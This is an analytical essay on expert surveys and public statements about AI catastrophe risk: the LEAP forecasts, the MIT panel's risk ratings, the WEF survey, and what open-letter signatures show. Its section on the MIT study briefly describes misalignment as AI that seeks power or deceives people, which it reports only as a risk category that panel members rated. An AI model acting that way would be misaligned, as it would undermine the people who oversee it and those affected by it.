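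### Who is on the panel

About once a month, LEAP sends the same people five or six questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by November 2025. The Institute looked in four places for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult.

| Group | Experts | Main sources of invitees |
|---|---|---|
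| AI policy researchers | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions |
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of American economists, and speakers and guests at economics conferences on AI |

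Invitees could also recommend colleagues. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same surveys. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than most polls take.

People connected with effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight in the first three surveys, which covered matters like electricity use and drug discovery, and the panel's forecasts barely changed. But people who study existential risk may well differ more from their colleagues on extinction than on those topics.

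The Institute's summary of the ninth survey doesn't give the number of respondents. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts (60 of them economists), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey, in August and September 2025. By February 2026, 54 economists were answering the panel's question about growth, so the number of economists in the ninth survey was probably similar or a little lower.

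### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and if it was rapid, with AI at least matching the best humans. It also asked for an estimate with no condition attached, and published the answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are the median expert's figures.

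| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The experts' forecasts imply that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, the ratio in the Institute's headline, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expected most of the danger to come after 2030, with a 1% risk by the end of that year and a 10% risk by the end of 2100.

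Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference between the scenarios by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that could happen. An expert who reasons this way could give a very low probability of catastrophe while expecting AI to kill thousands of people.

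The slow scenario only describes AI up to 2030, so the 2% estimate does not assume a century without powerful AI. In the panel's previous survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform top professionals in non-physical work would arrive this century, and a 75% chance that, if it did, it would come by 2065. Together these imply about a 60% chance by 2065. So many of the people who gave low estimates for the slow scenario probably still expected very capable AI within their grandchildren's lifetimes, and thought a gradual arrival would be much safer.

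Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths, because rapid progress might be more likely in a world with weak regulation or an arms race, and either could be dangerous at any speed of progress. The Institute says only that the comparison "partially" identifies the extra risk from rapid progress.

The experts' unconditional forecast of 5% for 2100 falls between the 12% from AI experts and the 2.13% from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold. The figure may be below 12% because of how LEAP's computer scientists were chosen, as well as because the panel includes economists and policy researchers. The Institute picked the computer scientists largely for their citations and conference papers, whereas many of the tournament's experts already had an interest in existential risk.

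A comparison with superforecasters in 2026 would be more useful, but the Institute's summary doesn't include superforecasters' or the public's answers to this question. Their answers to other questions are a poor guide, since superforecasters thought a much smaller AI disaster was more likely than experts did, and the public thought it was much less likely than experts did.

### How the scenarios combine

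Setting the 10% for rapid progress beside the superforecasters' 2.13% from 2022 would be misleading, because the 2.13% doesn't assume rapid progress. To get from conditional estimates to an overall one, a forecaster has to multiply the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario, and add up the results:

overall risk = (chance of slow × risk if slow) + (chance of moderate × risk if moderate) + (chance of rapid × risk if rapid)

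The summary has no risk estimate for the moderate scenario, so the table below assumes 5% by 2100. For slow and rapid progress, it uses the median expert's estimates of 2% and 10%. The first and last forecasters are invented. The second uses the average weights from the 69 economists in the study of AI's economic effects, and the third uses figures LEAP's experts gave in summer 2025.

| Forecaster | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk by 2100 |
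|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will improve much by 2030 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Economists' average weights | 39% | 47% | 14% | 4.5% |
| LEAP experts' average figures | 28% | 49% | 23% | 5.3% |
| Expects rapid progress | 10% | 30% | 60% | 7.7% |

All four agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario, yet the last one's overall estimate is more than two and a half times the first's. Similarly, a biologist who answers 3% and a computer scientist who answers 8% might disagree only about how fast AI will improve. Changing the assumed 5% for moderate progress to 3% would also lower the two middle results by about one percentage point.

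The published unconditional estimates allow a rough check that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose one person gave the median answers and thought moderate progress was as safe as slow progress. Their probability of rapid progress for 2030 could be at most about 24%, because anything higher would push their overall risk above 0.3%. If they thought moderate progress was more dangerous than slow progress, the limit would be lower. Rounding in the 0.3% could move the limit by about five percentage points, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other. Still, the limit is close to LEAP's 23% and above the economists' 14%, so the panel's answers seem reasonably consistent.

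LEAP asked its experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI progress. Its 23% is therefore a forecast of how many will choose the rapid scenario, not the probability of rapid progress. The Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then corrected its text after *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* set out why the two are different. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been rapid.

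Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of progress so rapid that 95% of the panel will vote for it, and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case only 5% will. This expert should expect an average vote of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%, but would answer 5% if predicting the most likely result. According to the same critique, respondents probably misunderstood the question because it was long and complicated. If most of them gave the chance of rapid progress instead, the 23% would be a suitable weight after all.

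The weights are also a year older than the risk estimates. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Superforecasters raised theirs by more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups might now give rapid progress a higher chance, which would raise an overall estimate even if they thought each scenario was as dangerous as before.

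### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The Institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With no scenario specified, the median expert put the chance at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, about twice the figures for AI alone. Assuming rapid AI progress, the estimate for 2100 rose to 15%. Asking both questions under the same scenario avoids the main flaw in the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, which asked about extinction after the arrival of general AI without naming a cause.

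The Institute divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

These shares suggest that the typical expert doesn't expect advanced AI to make other dangers much smaller. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% for AI from the 15% for all causes leaves about five percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about five points. These estimates are rough because the medians may come from different people. But if most experts had expected AI to prevent pandemics or wars on a large scale, the remainder should have been noticeably smaller in the rapid scenario.

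Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share disagreed and considered the main dangers other than AI substantial in their own right.

The question counts only catastrophes that AI directly causes, and part of this dispute may be over what counts as direct. Two experts who both expect a nuclear war in which commanders act on bad advice from an AI system could give different shares if one blames the AI and the other blames the commanders. An expert can also attribute a high share to AI while thinking the total risk is very low. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.03% and AI's part at 0.02% attributes two-thirds of it to AI, just like the median expert in the rapid scenario.

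### Why "experts" does not mean outside scientists

Of the 339 experts on the panel in November 2025, 152 (45%) were computer scientists or worked in the AI industry. Another 35% were policy researchers, many of whom study AI systems for a living, though they may not build them. Some work at general think tanks such as Brookings and RAND, and others at organisations devoted to AI, including GovAI and Epoch AI. The 68 economists are the only group clearly outside machine learning, though the Institute chose many of them because they write about AI. The panel has no separate groups of physicists, chemists, biologists or climate scientists.

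Murphy and colleagues weight the four groups equally, so if the ninth survey used the same method, economists accounted for a quarter of the result. That share is too small to infer the economists' own median from the panel's. The panel's median for 2100 would still be 5% if every economist had answered 0.01% and about two-thirds of the other experts had answered 5% or more, or if every economist had answered 30% and about two-thirds of the others had answered 5% or less.

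The Institute could easily settle the matter by breaking down the results of the catastrophe questions by expert category, as the report on the LEAP survey of August and September 2025 does for that survey's results. This would give economists' median directly, which would be one of the few estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe from any group of scientists outside machine learning.

Until then, the best clue comes from LEAP's first three surveys, in which differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. This makes it a little more likely that economists' estimates of catastrophe are close to the panel's 5%. But the groups were small (57 to 97 people each in the second survey), so the surveys could easily have missed a moderate difference. The questions were also mostly about how AI would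 improve and spread. When LEAP asked about growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress, economists and AI experts gave clearly different forecasts, so they may also disagree about how dangerous such progress would be.

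## Panels of risk specialists with broader definitions of catastrophe

The median LEAP expert saw a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. In another study, published in June 2026, a panel of specialists put the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by the same year at around 20% for several AI risks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second panel's definition of catastrophe also covered financial losses and damage to democracy. Both this study and the World Economic Forum's annual survey of global risks drew on a wider range of professions than the forecasting panels did, but neither included a question about how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

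### How the MIT panel rated 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Members gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the written reasons, and could change their own answers. About 79% completed all three rounds.

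The 24 risks ranged from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Members rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming "business as usual", with no new precautions specific to AI, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

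Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks that Saeri and colleagues list as most severe, and misalignment, their term for AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals.

| Risk | Catastrophic outcome, business as usual | Catastrophic outcome, pragmatic mitigations | Members claiming expertise |
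|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying that could lead to mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries release unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

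With mitigations, three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

### Where loss of control ranks

The study's closest category to "loss of control" is misalignment, which covers AI that seeks power or deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. The dangerous capabilities category includes some of the same scenarios. A third category, loss of human agency, mostly covers people voluntarily handing decisions over to AI.

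The panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of turning catastrophic, roughly the same as competitive dynamics and probably higher than false information. Misalignment missed the official top five because Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity across all five levels of harm. On that measure, a risk that most members expect to do moderate damage can outrank one that many consider harmless and a few consider disastrous. Members were divided in this way on misalignment, with some doubting that AI could have goals of its own and others thinking misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

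Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly presented the five most severe risks as the five most likely to turn catastrophic. The exact order is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) overlaps with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%).

With mitigations, the probability for misalignment fell by almost half, to below the figures for environmental harm and unemployment. The panel may think loss of control is easier to prevent than AI's effects on the climate or on jobs, but only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm, and most of the people who rated it may not have rated misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also point out that "pragmatic mitigations" was a deliberately brief description, so members may have imagined quite different policies.

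All 272 members could each choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Misalignment was again outside the top five.

### What counted as catastrophic

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it met any of ten criteria, which included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, global democratic collapse, a total surveillance state and a breakdown of infrastructure across a continent. According to MIT FutureTech, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panel members had to use the highest severity level that any of those harms reached. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore the estimated chance of at least one of the ten outcomes, and the study has no separate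 estimate for deaths.

Axios' summary is therefore misleading. It reported "a one-in-five chance" of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but a panel member could have given the same answer whether they expected an engineered plague or a computer virus that caused enormous financial damage and no deaths.

Some of the thresholds are fairly close to ordinary experience. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. One example of catastrophic infrastructure damage was "multiple countries without power". Read literally, this would include the hours-long blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, if AI had caused it, although "continental" collapse suggests something much worse.

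The question also didn't make clear whether to add up losses over the five years. One member thought losses from discrimination by AI systems would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe without any single disastrous event. Someone who took the question to be about a single event would have put the same losses at a lower severity level.

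The study defines catastrophic physical harm as more than 1 million deaths or an existential threat to humanity, so an answer could refer to anything from a pandemic smaller than Covid-19 to human extinction. The answers therefore give only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If panel members were consistent, their average probability of extinction through misalignment by 2030 was at most about 17%. This limit is of little use because almost nobody would have guessed a higher figure.

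Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the main results from LEAP and the 2022 tournament are medians. The team says that panel members disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a worried minority may have raised the means for some of the 18 risks above 10%.

The five-level scale may also have raised the figures. A member with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly would have given catastrophe a 20% chance. This could help explain why every risk was given at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even exposure to toxic content. One member wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, but still allowed "a small tail risk" for it. Even a single point is a 1% chance, over three times LEAP's median for the much larger catastrophe it asked about.

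Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". For comparison, they cite a Metaculus question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a weak check, because 20% and 2% are within an order of magnitude of each other, and a thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

### Adding up the risks, and subtracting the rest

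The 18 risks of 10% or more can't simply be combined into one number, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if every catastrophe the panel imagined fell under dangerous capabilities, even if it also fell under other categories, the chance would be only 21.5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the figures.

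The study also has no baseline for comparison. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the study's core researchers, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause and not only AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may not have increased the dangers but only become associated with them, because people now use it for almost everything. A panel member similarly asked whether "harm" meant all the damage an AI system does or only the damage beyond what would have happened without it.

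Grilo's objection matters most for familiar problems like fraud and inequality. If criminals who once wrote scam emails themselves now use a chatbot, the losses could count as harm from AI even if the total stayed the same. LEAP's separate questions about harm from AI and harm from all causes make that confusion easier to spot. The objection has much less force for a risk like misalignment, which could not exist without AI.

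The study can still be useful for its main purpose, which was to help governments and companies decide which risks to deal with first. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that the researchers were saying only that experts thought these risks worth attention now, not that they would definitely happen. A ranking can help set priorities even when the probabilities behind it are too high, provided they are too high by a similar amount for every risk.

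### Who was on the panel

Panel members needed either two years of relevant work or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. About 99% had the two years of work. A chemist or historian with no professional interest in AI would not have qualified, so the panel is not representative of scientists outside machine learning.

Of the 227 panel members whose type of organisation is listed, only nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, while 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. MIT also mentions risk managers from banks, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

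The published breakdown doesn't include academic disciplines, but many panel members are among the paper's 188 authors, whose affiliations give some idea of the mix. These include a philosophy department in Pretoria, an economics faculty in Warsaw, a law and technology institute in Tilburg, an animal welfare programme in British Columbia, a centre for human factors research in Australia and several computer science laboratories. Some of these people would count as outside machine learning by training, but may have spent years studying AI's effects. They know the arguments about AI risk far better than most of their colleagues, and may have entered the field because those arguments convinced them.

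Saeri and colleagues do not compare technical with non-technical members, and it would be hard to separate the two groups. Sixty per cent of the panel claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, which sounds like a technical subject, and 57% in failures of governance, which sounds non-technical, so at least 46 people must have claimed both. Comparing the ratings for technical and social risks would not show whether the two groups rate risks differently, because any difference could come from the risks themselves rather than the people who rated them.

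The panel shows that concern about large-scale harm from AI in the next few years extends well beyond the companies building it, but it can't show whether philosophers and computer scientists who study AI risk would give different probabilities of mass death.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts from academia, business, government, international organisations and civil society. They are less specialised than the MIT panel, and most of them probably work outside AI, so their answers are a better guide to opinion outside the field. But many are executives or officials, and the academics are not necessarily scientists.

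Respondents estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk, as the World Economic Forum points out. The four risks above it on the ten-year list were extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation and disinformation.

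People with no special stake in AI apparently consider it one of the world's most serious long-term problems, but not an immediate one. The median LEAP expert also expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2030. The two results can be compared only on timing, because a severity ranking doesn't include a probability of catastrophe. A respondent could give AI a high score because they feared extinction or because they expected it to put millions of people out of work. The Forum's own discussion of AI covers labour markets, societies and global security.

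A rank also depends on what else is on the list. AI could climb many places with little change in its own score if respondents expected other risks to fade, or if scores in the middle of the list were close together. "Likely impact", like "concern" in the AI Impacts survey, also doesn't separate how bad the effects would be from how likely they are, so someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction could rate AI very high or fairly low.

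On a separate question about risks in 2026, AI came eighth, according to the World Economic Forum, although only 4% of respondents (roughly 50 people) chose it. That was enough for eighth place because the answers were so widely spread. A small group may be very worried about AI in the near future while most respondents expect little harm from it within two years, which would fit both this result and AI's 30th place in the two-year ranking.

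The survey's closest question to the subject of catastrophe was about the outlook for broad groups of risks. For the next ten years, 12% of respondents chose the description "global catastrophic risks looming" for technological risks, and 40% chose it for environmental risks. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and technological risks include cyberattacks and misinformation as well as AI. LEAP's experts attributed between about 30% and 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, depending on how fast it improves. The Forum's respondents may disagree with them about AI, or they may have been thinking of floods, droughts and failed harvests, which can be catastrophic in the everyday sense without killing close to a tenth of humanity.

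## Signatures on public statements as evidence of belief

Physicists, biologists, economists and other scientists have signed public warnings about AI. It is hard to tell from their signatures what they believe, because the best-known statements ask for different things, and people can sign any of them without expecting a catastrophe.

| Statement | What signatories endorse | Why someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might sign |
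|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful AI | To slow the spread of misinformation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Because even a tiny chance deserves attention |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on AI that far outperforms humans, until it meets two conditions | To protect jobs or civil liberties |
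| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Urgent preparation for AI's economic effects | To prepare for mass unemployment |

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI is a non-profit whose president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist. The letter asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also objected to propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, and it didn't mention extinction.

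*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures for signatures before it published the letter. Anyone else could then sign online, and the early checks were poor. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that FLI had confirmed the signatures of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were fake. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported other false signatures, including those of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and of Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter.

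The Future of Life Institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review each name. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the signatory directly or found a public declaration by them. Its website shows 31,810 signatures on the pause letter, while Struckman and Kupiec report over 50,000 within two months. The checks may explain the difference. Anyone could sign the letter, so neither total is a count of scientists.

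Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not, in one signatory's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

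The respondents signed the letter anyway because they wanted AI companies, regulators and the public to take the risks more seriously. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Many respondents worried mainly about problems like misinformation, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction, and he argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

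The sample is small, most of the respondents named in the paper worked in computing or AI, and about three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all signatories feared extinction. But a few clear cases are enough to show that people sign letters they partly disagree with. Some signatories of a July 2026 letter about slowing down AI may also have disagreed with part of it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", although they were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

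### The extinction statement

Of the four statements, the one-sentence statement released by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in May 2023 deals most directly with catastrophe. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement is so short, signatories had much less to disagree with than in the pause letter. At least six of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents also signed it. One was Vardi, who had told them that "doomsday is not upon us" but declined to say whether it was coming.

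The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. The release's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", goes further than the statement, which is all that the signatories agreed to. Someone can want governments to prioritise both dangers while thinking that nuclear war is a hundred times more likely.

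The press release mentions economists, physicists, and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate, but gives no numbers. The signatories' job titles allow a rough count. The Center for AI Safety labels about half of the first 100 signatories "AI Scientists" and the rest "Other Notable Figures" in an October 2024 copy of its *Statement on AI Risk*. Only five of the "notable figures" have titles that clearly place them in natural science, medicine or nuclear engineering: the climate scientist Alan Robock, the infectious disease specialist Stephen Luby, the genomics researcher David Haussler, the nuclear and materials scientist Ju Li, and the physicist Martin Rees. Most of the others are executives, politicians, officials, lawyers and philosophers.

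Scientists from other fields are more common further down the list. The next table counts the people listed before the page's "Show More" button whose titles name one of five fields, excluding everyone labelled an AI scientist.

| Field named in title | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | about 25 |
| Physics or astronomy | 18 |
| Economics | 7 |
| Biology or biological engineering | 5 |
| Chemistry | 1 |

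These are undercounts, because many academics gave only a rank and a university. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb is listed as a professor "of Science", and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's title doesn't mention economics. Tegmark isn't counted among the physicists because CAIS labels him an AI scientist. The biologists include Kevin Esvelt of MIT, and the only chemist is Mamuka Matsaberidze of the Georgian Technical University.

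The signatories include 18 physicists and astronomers and one chemist, but this doesn't show that physicists are more worried than chemists. Eight of the 18 appear within a run of 11 names. CAIS may have grouped them that way, or they may have signed at around the same time because someone had contacted a number of physicists. If nobody made a similar effort to reach chemists, recruitment could explain the entire difference.

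### Superintelligence and the economy

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, makes a much stronger demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

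More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the statement when it came out, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) named among them the Nobel Prize-winning physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu. FLI's website now shows 134,015 signatures, but many are from members of the public. An earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

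An introductory note to the statement lists the concerns behind it, from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to national security and "potential human extinction". A physicist could sign because of any one of them. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could also support the ban, since they would lose nothing by it. A biologist who saw a 20% chance of extinction might still refuse to sign because they thought a ban would be unenforceable or would stop only the more careful developers.

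The economists' statement of July 2026 has a different subject, the effect of AI on the economy. Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. It warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand these changes and steer AI to benefit society. The only specific risk it names is "large-scale job displacement".

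The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), did not explain how the organisers had checked the original 200 or so names. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the total was approaching 2,000 two days later, and attributed this broad support to a text that was "tight and vague". The statement is 88 words long, according to The Next Web, and its main claims contain "may" or "could", so even an economist who expects growth to stay near its usual rate can sign it.

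LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, both signed the economists' statement, according to Silicon Canals. LeCun puts the chance of disaster at effectively zero, while Bengio's name was among the first on the extinction statement. If both could sign the economists' statement, a signature on it is almost no evidence of what a person believes about extinction. Brynjolfsson and Korinek had also signed the extinction statement, which is better evidence of their views.

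Acemoglu signed both the economists' statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. When he explained the first signature, he criticised the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", Axios reported. That would also be a good reason to oppose superintelligence, so neither signature establishes that he fears extinction, although he may.

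Days after the economists' statement appeared, Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders issued a declaration in Rome. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War was the organiser, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026). The participants warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over "existential decisions", and urged governments to halt both arms races, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). This concern clearly includes mass death, but a physicist who fears that a faulty AI system will help start a nuclear war need not believe that AI would ever threaten humanity by itself.

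*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is even less useful as evidence of what scientists believe, because many of its endorsements come from organisations such as trade unions and religious groups.

### The missing denominator

A list of signatories can show that some chemists are worried about AI, but not what share of them are. To calculate that share, we would need to know how many chemists had read the statement and decided whether to sign. The organisers can't know that number, because people see open letters on social media, in the news and in emails from colleagues.

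The number of signatures on a statement doesn't by itself show how many scientists agree with it, because it also depends on how many of those who agree see the statement and sign it. Suppose the world has 100,000 research chemists and 20 of them sign a statement. This could happen if half of all chemists agree with it, 1% of those who agree see it, and 4% of those who see it sign. It could also happen if only 1% of chemists agree, but 10% of them see it and 20% of those who see it sign. Support is 50 times as high in the first case.

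Collecting more names doesn't solve this problem. A list of 2,000 economists would show that at least 2,000 were willing to sign, but not whether the others agreed, disagreed or had never heard of the statement. CAIS could have learned far more about chemists' views by asking 1,000 of them, chosen at random, whether they agreed with its statement. Nonresponse would still have been a problem, as in any survey, but CAIS would have known how many people it had asked.

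The missing denominator also makes it impossible to measure changes in concern. The superintelligence statement has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter on FLI's website, but this doesn't show how much concern has grown, because the statements' demands differ, the later one had celebrity supporters such as Prince Harry, and far more people had used AI by 2025.

### What not signing reveals

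A missing signature is even weaker evidence of belief than a signature. Altman didn't sign the pause letter and criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but two months later he signed the extinction statement, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had objected to the proposed remedy, so his missing signature didn't show that he dismissed the danger.

Scientists outside AI have many other reasons not to sign. They may never have seen the statement, or they may avoid petitions on subjects outside their field. Some will dislike the organisers or the other signatories. Others may worry that talk of extinction distracts from climate change or disease.

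Not signing a public statement is only weak evidence of what a scientist believes. Suppose that one chemist in ten believes AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and that 1% of these chemists sign a statement saying so, compared with 0.1% of the others. A chemist who signs is then about 53% likely to hold the belief. For a chemist who doesn't sign, the probability falls only from 10% to about 9.9%. These numbers are invented, but the drop will be similarly small whenever only a small fraction of believers sign.

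A missing signature is more informative when we know that the person considered the statement and why they rejected it. For example, the CAIS press release noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had often said that he did not expect AI to destroy humanity, so his missing signature probably reflected disbelief. But we know this from what he said, and the missing signature adds very little.

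### How much weight a signature deserves

The best argument for taking signatures seriously is that signatories publicly stake their reputations on a particular text. An anonymous survey respondent can enter 10% without much thought and never have to defend it. Rees's colleagues at Cambridge can ask him why he signed, and his name will still be on the list if the warning later looks foolish. All signatories also endorse the same wording, so nobody has to guess which question each had in mind.

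Readers can also use the names to judge whether a signatory knows something relevant. Robock is known for his research on nuclear winter, and Allison Macfarlane, another signatory of the extinction statement, once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their agreement with a sentence that places AI alongside nuclear war carries more weight than that of Grimes, a musician who also signed. Few surveys provide this kind of information about individual respondents.

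However, signers may risk little. CAIS wrote in its introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which was probably true for many scientists before 2023. But later signers joined a list that already included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies. Signing might have been embarrassing in some departments and good for a career in others.

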